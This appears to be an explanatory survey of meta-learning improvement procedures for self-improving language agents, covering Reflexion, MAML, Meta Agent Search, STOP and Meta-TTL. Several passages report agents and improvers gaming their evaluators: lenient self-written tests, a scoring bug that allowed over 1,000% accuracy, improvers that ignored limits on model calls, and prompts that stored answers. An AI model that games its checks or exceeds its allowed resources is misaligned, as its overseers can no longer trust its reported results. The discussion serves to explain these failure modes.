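# Meta-learning improvement procedures for self-improving agents

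## What is an improvement procedure, and what does it mean to learn one?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions. The model reads a description of a situation, writes what to do next, and receives the outcome as text. A self-improving agent also changes itself in response to those outcomes, for example by adding a note to its memory, rewriting its instructions, building a new tool, or retraining the underlying model. People usually decide in advance how experience leads to changes. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, leaves part of that decision to a second learning process. Researchers let agents improve themselves on many tasks under different rules, and keep the rules under which the agents improve most. They hope these rules will also work on new tasks.

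### One game, two attempts

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) includes a record of an agent playing a small text game, an example simple enough to illustrate most of the field's vocabulary. The game describes a room with a bed, two desks, six drawers and six shelves, and the task is to examine a mug with the desk lamp. On its first attempt, the agent went to desk 1, where the game listed both a lamp and a mug. It picked up the mug, then went looking for a lamp. At desk 2, which had no lamp, it wrote that it had found one and tried twice to use it. It got the reply that nothing happened, and failed the task.

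Before the agent's second attempt, a language model wrote it a short note based on the record of the first. According to the note, the agent had failed because it searched in the wrong order and should have looked for the lamp before the mug. The note also included the lamp's location, desk 1. This time the agent went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

The same pretrained language model, called the base model, wrote the moves on both attempts, but the text around it differed. Most methods in this field leave the base model's numerical weights unchanged. The agent configuration is everything around or inside the base model that one can change to alter behaviour: prompts, memory, tools, code and, in some methods, the weights. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the configuration as a pair consisting of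 the model's weights and a "scaffold" of prompts, memory, tools and control logic.

The improvement procedure is the rule that turns a configuration and its recorded experience into a new configuration. If $c_k$ is the configuration on attempt $k$, and $H_k$ is the record of all attempts so far with their scores, the procedure is a function $f$:

$$c_{k+1} = f(c_k, H_k)$$

Papers use different names for $f$. Ren and colleagues call it an update operator. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls it a self-evolving strategy. *META-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which learns it as written instructions, calls it a self-improvement policy. Other names include "update protocol", "adaptation policy" and "Meta-Skill". The task agent is the part of a system that plays the game, and the meta agent is the part that carries out the improvement procedure by modifying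 agents. Both can run on the same base model with different prompts.

### Why the procedure is a learning algorithm

Mitchell (1997) gives a standard definition of learning, in which an algorithm learns if its measured performance on a task improves with experience. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) illustrates this with a biologist who has measured three specimens of a new insect species, at 16, 12 and 15 centimetres, and wants to predict the length of the next one. The biologist has learned if the prediction is better after the measurements than before.

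Averaging the three lengths gives a prediction of a little over 14 centimetres. A biologist who had measured hundreds of other species might guess lower, because insects that long are rare. Both predictions use the same measurements but different rules, and the more cautious rule comes from experience with other species.

An improvement procedure maps an agent's past attempts to its future behaviour, much as the averaging rule does for the biologist. If the attempts get better, the procedure meets Mitchell's definition of learning, even if the weights don't change and the lesson is a paragraph of English.

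The procedure used in the lamp game could also be improved. According to the note, the agent failed because it searched in the wrong order, yet on the winning attempt it again took the mug before turning to the lamp. It was the remark about desk 1 that helped. A better diagnosis would have been that the agent reached for a lamp the game had not listed, and a note telling it to check the list first would have been useful in other rooms too. An improvement procedure determines whether to record facts about the room or habits of play, and how far to trust the model's own account of a failure, and some of these choices will produce better players than others.

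### Reflexion, a hand-written procedure

The note in the lamp game came from a loop that Shinn and colleagues designed themselves. An acting model plays one attempt from start to finish. An evaluator scores the record of that attempt, often only as pass or fail. A reflecting model then reads the record, the score and any notes in memory, and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead. That account goes into memory, the game resets, and the acting model starts again with the notes in its context. The loop can end once the evaluator accepts an attempt.

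The researchers made all the choices that shape the learning. In the household games, the agent reflects if it repeats an action and gets the same response for more than three cycles, or if it has taken more than 30 actions. In a variant, a language model judges the attempt instead. Memory holds the last three notes. For programming tasks, it holds only one, and the evaluator is a set of at most six tests that the model writes itself. The thresholds and the prompt that requests the reflection stay the same, however often the notes turn out to be useless.

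Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, distinguish a cognitive level, on which an agent learns a task, from a metacognitive level, on which something monitors and adjusts that learning. They place Reflexion on the cognitive level. They argue that fixed loops designed by humans run into trouble when the tasks move to a domain where the designers' assumptions no longer hold. For example, a loop that relies on checkable answers gets little useful feedback in a domain without them. The loop can also stop helping as the agent improves, much as simple corrections stop helping an athlete who has moved past the early stages. They support this argument with a handful of case studies and acknowledge that the claim still needs systematic testing.

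In Shinn and colleagues' method, reflection relies on abilities the base model already has, and they expected the method to get better as base models did. Lou and colleagues think instead that pretraining on text does not teach a model to improve across attempts, and that this skill needs its own optimisation. The disagreement matters because meta-learning has little to add if stronger base models reflect well under any sensible prompt.

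### Choosing the procedure by its results

Suppose a researcher tests several reflection prompts instead of committing to one in advance. One candidate is an instruction to explain what went wrong. Another is an instruction to list where every object was, and only then to suggest a plan. The researcher runs the full series of attempts on many games under each prompt and compares how the scores change from attempt to attempt. The researcher keeps the prompt with the better series of scores, a person or a language model writes a variation on it, and the comparison starts over.

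There are now two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop an agent makes repeated attempts at one task, and its configuration changes between attempts. The outer loop changes the improvement procedure according to how well the inner loops go. Let $\phi$ stand for the changeable part of the procedure, here the wording of the reflection prompt. The outer loop looks for

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{g}\big(S(g,\phi)\big)$$

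where $g$ is a task from the set on which the procedure learns (the meta-training tasks) and $S(g,\phi)$ is a score for the whole series of attempts at $g$. The outer loop may hold on to a single best candidate. It may also keep an archive, which is a stored population of earlier agents from which it makes new variants.

Research on neural networks used this structure well before language agents existed. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an inner algorithm that solves a task, such as classifying images, and an outer algorithm that updates the inner one to improve a further objective, such as how fast the inner algorithm learns. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the inner loop runs over the examples of one task and the outer loop runs over a set of tasks. The game-playing agent's inner loop runs over attempts instead of examples.

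A reflection prompt can be judged only by how the agent plays afterwards, so comparing prompts takes many rounds of play. Testing 20 candidate prompts on ten games with six attempts each takes 1,200 rounds, and even that may not show which prompt is better, because a language model's output varies from run to run. The designer must also decide how much the later attempts should count, since an agent that does well on its first attempt and stays at that level has a good configuration but hasn't learned anything.

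The number of tasks also matters, because with a single game the outer loop could succeed by writing the lamp's position into the reflection prompt. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* allows training on one task as a limiting case, but researchers more often sample from a family of tasks, so that a prompt scores well only if it helps across the family.

### Unseen tasks and unseen domains

The test of a learned procedure is a task that was absent from meta-training. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual form: the meta-parameters stay fixed throughout, while the learner adapts to each test task in a limited number of inner steps. For the game player, this means that the researcher freezes the reflection prompt and the agent goes on collecting notes as before. (Some newer systems lift the freeze and let agents rewrite the procedure as well.)

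An unseen task is a new instance of a familiar kind of task, such as finding a different object in another room. An unseen domain is a kind of task that did not occur in meta-training, such as helping a customer change a flight. Success on unseen tasks is much weaker evidence of a general skill than success in unseen domains. A prompt for the reflecting model to note the contents of every drawer could work well in a hundred new rooms and be useless at an airline's help desk. The line between the two also depends on how finely one sorts tasks into kinds, so it helps to check any claim about a new domain against the list of training tasks.

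### What the evaluator does

Both loops depend on an evaluator, meaning the tests, metric, judge model or people used to score changes and decide which to keep. In Reflexion's inner loop, the evaluator also determines when the agent stops. If the model's own tests pass a faulty program, the agent submits it and learning ends there. When a correct program fails the tests, the reflecting model has to explain an error that does not exist. Shinn and colleagues considered this second mistake less harmful, since the model may still notice that the test is wrong and leave the program unchanged.

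The same mistakes affect more tasks in the outer loop, because the evaluator's scores there determine which procedure is used for every later task. A reflection prompt that led agents to write lenient tests would score very highly if the evaluator relied on those tests. What the evaluator rewards can also change over time (evaluator drift), so that rising scores no longer indicate progress toward the original aim.

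### Learning to learn before language models

Schmidhuber (1987), in *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, held that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. The strategies for improving strategies could also be improved, so he proposed applying some initial strategies to themselves under a kind of evolutionary pressure. His experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference, and he judged the computers of the day far too weak to make one likely.

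One of Schmidhuber's starting points was EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that modified its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, repeat his criticism that EURISKO relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove bad rules, so the user did most of the evaluation.

In the 1990s researchers turned to series of related tasks. Thrun, working on object recognition, studied learners that face a stream of tasks and carry knowledge from one to the next, so that they generalise better from less data. Thrun and Pratt (1998) then introduced a book-length collection on the subject, *Learning to Learn*. Ren and colleagues summarise its concern as reusable inductive biases, the assumptions a learner must bring to its data to generalise, such as the experienced biologist's suspicion of very long insects.

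Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced a hand-written rule with a learned one in the most literal way. A neural network ordinarily trains by gradient descent. At each step the training program computes how the error $f$ changes with each of the network's parameters $\theta$ (the gradient) and moves the parameters a little way downhill, with a step size $\alpha_t$:

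$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha_t \nabla f(\theta_t)$$

People designed this rule and its many refinements. Andrychowicz and colleagues put a small neural network $g$, with parameters $\phi$ of its own, in place of the designed step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t(\nabla f(\theta_t), \phi)$$

They then trained $\phi$, again by gradient descent, to keep the average error low over many training problems. They counted the error at every step of a run because the last step's error alone gave the optimiser too little to learn from. $\theta$ corresponds to the notes in the lamp game, and $\phi$ to the reflection prompt.

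For Andrychowicz and colleagues, a learned rule generalises if it works on problems it was not trained on, since its training examples are whole problems rather than data points. They cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no algorithm for combinatorial optimisation can beat a random strategy in expectation. A learned rule therefore gains by fitting some class of problems, and there is less reason to expect that gain on problems further from that class.

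In the earlier work, $\phi$ was a list of numbers, and researchers could compute which way to adjust each one. When a language agent's procedure is written as a prompt, there is no such gradient to follow, so researchers have to find good wordings by trying them out. The alternative is to put the procedure into a model's weights, where numerical training applies again.

### How the field now defines self-improvement

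Ren and colleagues define self-improvement as a lasting change that an update rule makes to the agent's configuration, using signals from the agent's own activity. If an action in the game has no effect and the agent tries something else, that adaptation does not count, because it is lost at the reset. Gao and colleagues require that the change depend on the agent's experience, that it persist and alter behaviour, and that the system have some way to explore or start learning on its own initiative. They call full autonomy an aspiration and also include much weaker cases, even prompting that only responds to feedback.

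Reflexion is a borderline case. Its notes last beyond a single attempt, but Ren and colleagues want changes to the scaffold to last beyond a single task, and a note about desk 1 is useless once the agent leaves the room. A learned reflection prompt does last, since it is meant for use on the next task. However, an outer loop set up by researchers often makes that lasting change, while the agent only supplies the experience.

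Neither survey requires the procedure to be learned. Gao and colleagues write the aim of the field as

$$\max_{f} \sum_{j=0}^{n} U(\Pi_j, \mathcal{T}_j)$$

where $U$ measures how well the agent $\Pi_j$ does on task $\mathcal{T}_j$, and $f$ is the strategy that produces each agent from the one before. The formula leaves open who does the maximising. With Reflexion, people did it, by thinking up a loop and trying it out. To learn an improvement procedure is to let a search over $f$ do part of that work.

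## How does searching for an agent configuration relate to learning an improvement procedure?

One way to get a better agent is to try many configurations, varying the prompts or the code, and keep the one that scores best. A researcher can search over improvement procedures in the same way, keeping the one under which agents improve most. Changing how candidates are scored is sometimes enough to turn one search into the other. But a configuration that does well on the tasks used in a search may be poor at learning new ones, so success in one kind of search doesn't guarantee success in the other.

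### Both searches in one notation

Let $J(c,g)$ be the average score of an agent with configuration $c$ on a single attempt at task $g$. Configuration search looks for the $c$ with the highest score across tasks:

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c} \; \mathbb{E}_{g}\big(J(c,g)\big)$$

A search for an improvement procedure varies $\phi$, the changeable part of the procedure, and adds up the scores over a whole series of attempts, from a starting configuration $c_0$ through each update $c_{k+1} = f_\phi(c_k, H_k)$:

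$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{g}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K} w_k \, J(c_k,g)\Big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of updates, and the weights $w_k$ determine how much each attempt counts. Lou and colleagues, who learn $\phi$ as written instructions, weight each attempt by its position, so the sixth attempt counts six times as much as the first. In meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward on many tasks, the early attempts often have zero weight. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes this convention, in which the agent gets some episodes to adapt and researchers judge only its performance afterward.

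If the agent makes no updates, $K$ is 0 and the sum has only one term, $J(c_0,g)$. The procedure never runs, so $\phi$ has no effect and only $c_0$ is left to choose. Configuration search is therefore the special case without updates.

### Learning a starting point: MAML

It is also possible to search for $c_0$ while scoring the agent after its updates. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, did this for neural networks, and their method goes by the name MAML. It learns the network's initial weights $\theta$. On each training task $i$, the network takes one or a few ordinary gradient steps from $\theta$, using a handful of examples. With a single step of size $\alpha$, and with $L_i$ as the error on the task, the new weights are

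$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

The outer loop then adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the total error after the step, $\sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$. It measures this error on fresh examples from each task, so that memorising the first handful doesn't help.

Scoring a starting point before or after updates can change which one a search selects. Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and there are two tasks. The error on the first is $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$, which is lowest at 0, and the error on the second is $2(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. Without updates, the best compromise is $\theta = 0.8$, where the total error is 0.4. If the model instead takes one gradient step on each task with step size $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{4}$, the step on the second task lands exactly on 1 from any starting point, so the best start is the one that suits the first task. Starting from 0 gives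 a total error of 2 before the step and 0 after it, while starting from 0.8 leaves an error of 0.18 after the step. A search that scored only the error before the step would therefore choose 0.8 over 0, even though 0 gives the lower error after it.

Finn and colleagues contrast MAML with methods that learn the update rule, such as the learned optimiser of Andrychowicz and colleagues. MAML keeps gradient descent as the rule, although Finn and colleagues note that the step size $\alpha$ could also be learned. The equivalent for a language agent would be to keep a standard reflection loop and search for an initial prompt from which that loop improves quickly.

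### When a configuration is also a procedure

Ren and colleagues count an agent's rules for updating its memory as part of the scaffold, and so as part of the configuration. These rules turn old memory and new experience into new memory. If a search gives each candidate a single attempt with an empty memory, the rules can't affect the score, so the search can't distinguish good rules from bad ones. If each candidate gets six attempts and carries its memory forward, candidates with better rules score higher. The search is then learning an improvement procedure, even if its code is the same and its designers still call it a search for agents.

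Some agents can also rewrite the part of themselves that does the rewriting. In that case $\phi$ is part of $c$. If $a_k$ is the part of the agent that does the task, each update changes both parts:

$$(a_{k+1}, \phi_{k+1}) = f_{\phi_k}(a_k, \phi_k, H_k)$$

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the task agent and the meta agent in one editable program, so a search over such programs covers both agent configurations and improvement procedures.

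### A toy example

Suppose a configuration search on two tasks has found configuration X, which scores 0.9 on both. X has no procedure for improving, and on a new task it scores 0.2 however often it tries. Procedure Y starts at 0.3 on every task, old or new, and gains 0.2 with each update, so it scores 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 over four attempts. Which one looks better depends on the attempts that count and the tasks in the test:

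| What counts | X on a seen task | X on a new task | Y on any task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average of four attempts | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average with weights 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Fourth attempt only | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

On the two seen tasks, Y never beats X, even when the score covers the whole series of attempts. A researcher who tested only on those tasks would keep X and would discover the 0.2 only after using X on other tasks.

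X is sometimes the better choice, though. If an agent has one attempt at each task, X is better unless more than 86% of the tasks are new. If the average of four attempts matters, Y is better once more than 43% are new. If only the fourth attempt matters, Y is at least as good however many are new.

X could have reached 0.9 by storing answers. A procedure can also store answers, for example in a reflection prompt that contains the lamp's position. If $\phi$ contained the solutions to both seen tasks, their scores would jump from 0.3 to 0.9 in one update, which would look like very fast learning.

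### Searching for agent code

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) uses a language model to write agents as computer programs. It describes any such search by three choices: which agents the search can express (the search space), how it explores them (the search algorithm), and how it scores them (the evaluation function). Earlier searches often varied only the wording of prompts. Code can also express the order of steps, the use of tools, and the division of work among several calls to the model.

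The Meta Agent Search algorithm begins with an archive of agents designed by people. One design asks the base model to reason step by step, and another has several copies of the model debate the answer. At each iteration, the meta agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent and programs it, then reviews its proposal twice for novelty and mistakes. The new agent then answers a set of validation questions. If the program crashes, the meta agent gets up to five tries to repair it. The new agent then joins the archive along with its score.

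*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) reduces Meta Agent Search to a loop of sampling an agent, evaluating it and repeating, and places AutoFlow and Weak-for-Strong in the same class. The meta agent carries out an improvement procedure, since it turns a record of scored agents into a new agent. But Hu and colleagues wrote that procedure themselves and it stays the same throughout, so Meta Agent Search is in effect one long inner loop with no outer loop.

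Adding the outer loop would take much more computation. In one experiment, the search ran for 25 iterations and tested each agent five times on 20 validation questions, for a total of 2,500 answers. Comparing 20 sets of instructions for the meta agent would take 50,000 answers, even with one search per set. Hu and colleagues suggest using the same method to improve the meta agent in future work.

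Hu and colleagues ran separate searches in five domains, using GPT-4 for the meta agent and the cheaper GPT-3.5 for the agents it wrote. The gains were clearest in mathematics, where the best agent answered 53.4% of the questions correctly, against 39.0% for the best human-designed agent, and in reading comprehension, where the scores were 79.4 and 65.8. The gains were smaller on a test of general knowledge (3.7 points) and one of graduate-level science (3.0 points). The 95% confidence intervals there extended about 3 points either way, so those differences may be due to chance. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer the harder questions under any design.

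They then took the three best agents from the mathematics search and tested them, unchanged, on other sets of questions. GSM8K and GSM-Hard are further sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except for reading, which has a score out of 100:

| Agent | Original maths set | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | Reading | General knowledge | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
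| Best design by people in each column | 39.0 | 43.6 | 18.0 | 65.8 | 65.9 | 31.6 |
| Maths agent 1 | 53.4 | 69.5 | 31.2 | 70.4 | 62.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths agent 2 | 50.2 | 64.5 | 30.1 | 70.4 | 67.0 | 28.7 |
| Maths agent 3 | 47.4 | 64.9 | 27.6 | 71.9 | 64.8 | 29.9 |
| Agent from a search in that domain | 53.4 | – | – | 79.4 | 69.6 | 34.6 |

The agents transferred well to other mathematics problems but less well to reading. On reading, two of them achieved about a third of the gain produced by a search dedicated to reading, and the other achieved a little under half. They showed no clear gain in general knowledge or science. The agent with the highest mathematics score scored lower on general knowledge than all seven human-designed agents, though the differences were within the uncertainty.

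Transfer to other base models was also mixed. Hu and colleagues tested it on easy ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, each at most five by five squares, and applies it to a new grid. The three agents with the best test scores under GPT-3.5 scored 12.7% to 13.7%, against 8.0% for the best human-designed agent. Under GPT-4, the same three scored 30.0% to 37.0%, against 23.0%. Under Claude Sonnet, the strongest model tested, one agent scored 48.3%, but the other two scored 38.7% and 39.7%, about the same as a standard design in which the model criticises and revises its own answer (39.3%).

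The agent that ranked first of the three with GPT-3.5 ranked last with every other model. The three were only a point apart with GPT-3.5, so their original order may have meant little. Hu and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that GPT-3.5 needs an elaborate feedback system because it is poor at judging and refining answers, whereas stronger models do better with simpler feedback and more rounds of revision. If that is right, some of what a configuration search finds compensates for one model's weaknesses and becomes unnecessary with a better model.

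All these transfer tests moved a finished design to the new setting. No agent changed its configuration there, so the results can't show how well the meta agent would improve agents in a new domain. The five separate searches are better evidence on that point, because they differed only in the task description, and each found an agent that scored higher than the human-designed ones. Hu and colleagues wrote the search procedure by hand, and it worked more widely than any other part of the experiment.

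Solving an ARC puzzle involves a small amount of learning. Each puzzle has its own rule, and an agent can write a candidate program, check it against the examples and revise it before answering. The search therefore favours agents that learn well within a puzzle, which is why Hu and colleagues place their work partly under learning to learn. The agent does not carry what it learns over to the next puzzle.

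### Searching for an improver

A year earlier, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) had searched for an improvement procedure in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. An improver is a program $I$ that takes a scoring function $u$, an existing solution $s$ and access to a language model $L$, and returns a new solution that should score higher. The solutions are programs too. The researchers wrote the first improver themselves. It prompts the model for several better versions of the solution and returns the one with the highest score.

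They score an improver by how good its solutions are on average over a set $D$ of tasks:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

In the notation used above, $s$ is the starting configuration $c_0$ and the improver's code is $\phi$. There is one update, and only the score after it counts. An improver is itself a program with a score, so Zelikman and colleagues could give it to itself as the thing to improve:

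$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

The language model's weights stay the same throughout, and only the code that constructs its prompts and processes its replies changes.

The main experiment used a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones, and some of the labels are wrong. A solution is a program that learns from the labelled strings and predicts the true labels of new ones. Over five runs with GPT-4, the average score on fresh instances of the puzzle rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement, though not steadily in every run. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use standard search methods. One version, from the tenth round, kept the three best solutions so far and shifted its effort between refining them and trying something new, depending on which had been working better.

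To test transfer, Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers, from the fourth round, and applied it to five other programming tasks without further changes:

| Task | Starting solution | After the first improver | After the learned improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between grids of strings | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
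| Dividing a graph in two (max-cut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The bit puzzle without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The learned improver beat the first one on all five tasks, by over 50 points on one and only 1.5 on another. This tests the improvement procedure because the improver starts from an ordinary solution to each task and has to make it better. The test is small, though, with one hand-picked improver and no error margins. Each task is to write a short program that a computer can score in moments, and one task is a simpler form of the training puzzle.

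The transfer comparison also lacks a stronger baseline. On the original puzzle, Zelikman and colleagues tried a simple improver that repeatedly prompts for a better version of its best solution until its budget runs out. It averaged 64.2%, compared with about 61% for their first improver. They left it out of the transfer comparison, so plain repetition might have achieved some of the same gains.

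Self-improvement depended heavily on the base model. With GPT-3.5, the average score fell from round to round, and only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. Mixtral, an openly available model, also got worse, but more slowly, because most of its edits were harmless changes to wording and documentation. GPT-3.5's ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too crude or wrong. It started with a higher score than GPT-4, at 65%, because GPT-4's early solutions were more ambitious and ran out of time more often. A model's score with the first improver was therefore a poor predictor of whether it could write a better one. These models are years out of date, and the experiment doesn't show whether later ones would gain more from this process or need it less.

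Faults in the scoring also affected which improvers the search kept. In an early version of the bit puzzle, a program could score over 1,000% accuracy by returning its predictions in an array of an unexpected shape. When Zelikman and colleagues didn't strictly enforce the limits on calls to the model, improvers that ignored the limits did better, so the search was more likely to select them.

### How much the training tasks can guarantee

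Zelikman and colleagues also prove a bound on how far an improver's training score can mislead. Suppose the $n$ training tasks are independent draws from some larger distribution of tasks, and every score lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every improver of up to $l$ characters has a training score within $\epsilon$ of its average score on new tasks from the same distribution, where

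$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{l \ln|\Sigma| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

and $|\Sigma|$ is the number of characters in the alphabet. Longer programs need more tasks because there are more of them, and so more chances that one of them fits the training tasks by luck.

For an improver of 2,000 characters in an alphabet of 100, being 95% sure of an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 requires more than 900,000 tasks. The experiment used five identical copies of one task. This is a worst-case calculation, and real improvers may generalise from far fewer tasks, but the theory doesn't guarantee anything about results at this scale. It also doesn't cover tasks from a different distribution, which the transfer test was about.

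The proof depends only on the length of the program and the number of tasks, so it applies equally to an agent configuration and gives no reason to expect procedures to generalise better. If learned procedures do transfer better, there must be another reason, perhaps the information they can access. Zelikman and colleagues kept the training tasks out of the prompts with which the model rewrote the improver, so the model had no answers to copy into the code.

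### Delayed credit

In configuration search, a candidate's score on a task measures the candidate itself. When an agent can change its own improvement procedure $\phi$, its score right after the change is almost no evidence of whether the change was good, because revising $\phi$ doesn't affect the agent's work on the current task. The effects begin with the next configuration, and if the revision changes how the agent rewrites $\phi$, they may take another generation to appear. A search that selects agents by current scores can therefore discard one with a much better $\phi$ because its task code got slightly worse.

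Zelikman and colleagues scored an improver by its solutions, which measures only one step of improvement. They acknowledge that an improver can be better at ordinary tasks without being better at improving itself. For example, some of GPT-3.5's improvers replaced bits of text at random, with a low probability for each line. These replacements rarely hit anything important in a short solution, but they were more likely to break an improver's own code because it was longer.

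It is hard to define skill at improving improvers without circularity, because the improved improver must also be judged. Zelikman and colleagues propose a definition based on a biased coin. With probability $\lambda$, the improver works on ordinary tasks and is scored on the results. Otherwise it produces a new version of itself, and the coin is flipped again for that version. The version produced after $j$ rounds of self-improvement is therefore scored with probability $\lambda(1-\lambda)^j$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the improver's own work gets half the weight, its first successor's work gets a quarter, and the next successor's gets an eighth.

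On average the process takes $1/\lambda$ calls to an improver, so a small $\lambda$ gives more credit for distant successors but takes more computation. Zelikman and colleagues used the simpler one-step score in their experiments. Even *Hyperagents*, whose agents can rewrite their whole improvement procedure, selects parents in its main experiments by their own task scores and how many working offspring they already have, without considering the quality of those offspring.

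## How can an improvement procedure be learned as written instructions?

Meta-TTL learns an improvement procedure as a prompt. TTL stands for test-time learning, in which an agent gets better over repeated attempts at a task after its training has ended. Lou and colleagues begin with a generic instruction to study the last attempt and give feedback. A language model proposes new versions of that instruction, and the outer loop keeps a version if agents do better with it. The result is a long prompt in plain English that a person can read and edit and another model can follow.

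The method has changed since it first appeared. ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, lists it as *Learning to Learn-at-Test-Time*, with experiments on two benchmarks. Lou and colleagues later added a third benchmark, and their September 2026 version has a new outer loop and new results. Scores from different versions aren't comparable because the number of attempts and other details also changed.

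### From one attempt to the next

The system has two language models. The task agent, which Lou and colleagues call the actor, works from a system prompt $\rho$, a text of standing instructions. The meta agent writes that prompt. After attempt $k$ the environment returns to its starting state. The meta agent then reads the record $H_k$ of all attempts so far and writes the system prompt for the next one:

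$$\rho_{k+1} \sim f_\phi(\,\cdot \mid \rho_k, H_k)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that the new prompt is a random draw, since a language model can reply differently to the same input. The outer loop changes only the meta-prompt $\phi$, which is the instructions the meta agent follows, and leaves both models' weights fixed. The new system prompt completely replaces the old one, so information from earlier attempts reaches the task agent only if the meta agent includes it in the new prompt.

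In one session, the task agent worked for an airline, and a simulated customer wanted to move a basic economy booking to a nonstop flight. The airline doesn't allow flight changes on basic economy bookings, so the agent first upgraded the booking. The customer then told it to go ahead with the new flight and named a card for the refund. The agent asked whether the customer wished to proceed. The customer said yes and ended the conversation before the agent could change the flight, and the attempt scored 0.

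The meta agent traced the failure to the needless question. It added one rule telling the agent to make a change as soon as the customer has clearly approved it and the policy allows it. On the second attempt, the agent changed the flight and scored 1. The meta agent then checked that the agent had followed the rule, kept the rule, and removed an unsupported promise about when the refund would arrive. The third attempt also scored 1.

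### Scoring a whole session

A session is a series of $K$ attempts at one task. Lou and colleagues score it by the weighted area under the learning curve, or W-AUC, in which attempt $k$ has weight $k$:

$$\text{W-AUC} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} k \, J_k}{J_{\max} \sum_{k=1}^{K} k}$$

$J_k$ is the score on attempt $k$, and $J_{\max}$ is the highest score the task allows. Suppose the maximum is 1 and an agent scores 0.6 on each of three attempts. Its W-AUC is $(0.6 + 1.2 + 1.8)/6 = 0.60$. An agent that scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 has the same average score but a W-AUC of $(0.3 + 1.2 + 2.7)/6 = 0.70$. The same scores in reverse order give 0.50. The airline session, with scores of 0, 1 and 1, has a W-AUC of 0.83.

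W-AUC rewards high scores as well as rising ones, so an agent that scores 0.7 three times also gets 0.70. This matters less when researchers compare two meta-prompts on the same task agent, because a meta-prompt takes effect only after the first attempt, so the first scores differ only by chance. The first attempt also has only a sixth of the weight in a session of three attempts, and a twenty-first in a session of six.

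### Separating facts from strategy

In each round of the outer loop, the agent runs a full session on one training task under the current meta-prompt. A language model reads the session and lists the facts specific to that task. It then rereads the session with this list, works out why the agent failed to adapt, and proposes a new meta-prompt with a strategy meant for any task. For example, the location of a pistol is a fact about one game, while a rule to list the items the agent walked past would be a strategy.

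The current and new meta-prompts each run a session on every validation task. The new one replaces the current one only if its average score is higher, after an adjustment for differences between tasks.

An earlier version without a separate step for facts shows why one is needed. It trained on three text adventures, Detective, Zork 1 and Temple. In the first few rounds, the proposing model named Detective in the meta-prompt, as if it were the only game. Detective's W-AUC rose to 0.621, while the other two stayed at 0.141 and 0.193. In round 7 the model added a rule to identify the game first and ignore facts about any other. The final meta-prompt still contained 31 lines about Detective, 18 about Temple and 10 about Zork 1.

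Lou and colleagues then deleted those lines and tested the meta-prompt again, on the same three games and on three others. GPT-5 was the meta agent in one set of tests and GLM-5, an open model, in the other:

| Meta-prompt | GPT-5, training games | GPT-5, new games | GLM-5, training games | GLM-5, new games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Learned, with facts | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
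| Learned, facts deleted | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

With GPT-5, deleting the facts removed nearly all of the gain on the training games. The meta-prompt had mostly stored answers, like the reflection prompt that contains the lamp's position. On the new games, deleting the facts raised the gain from 0.05 to 0.11, so the facts had been doing harm there even though the meta-prompt included the rule to ignore them. Since the two learned meta-prompts differ only in the deleted lines, this is good evidence that the strategies account for the transfer, although it comes from only three new games.

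### Why each task needs its own scale

A plain average over validation tasks would favour whichever task has the largest swings in score. The earlier version provides an example with two candidate meta-prompts, here called A and B:

| | Detective | Zork 1 | Temple | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W-AUC of A | 0.783 | 0.131 | 0.199 | 0.371 |
| W-AUC of B | 0.675 | 0.161 | 0.207 | 0.348 |
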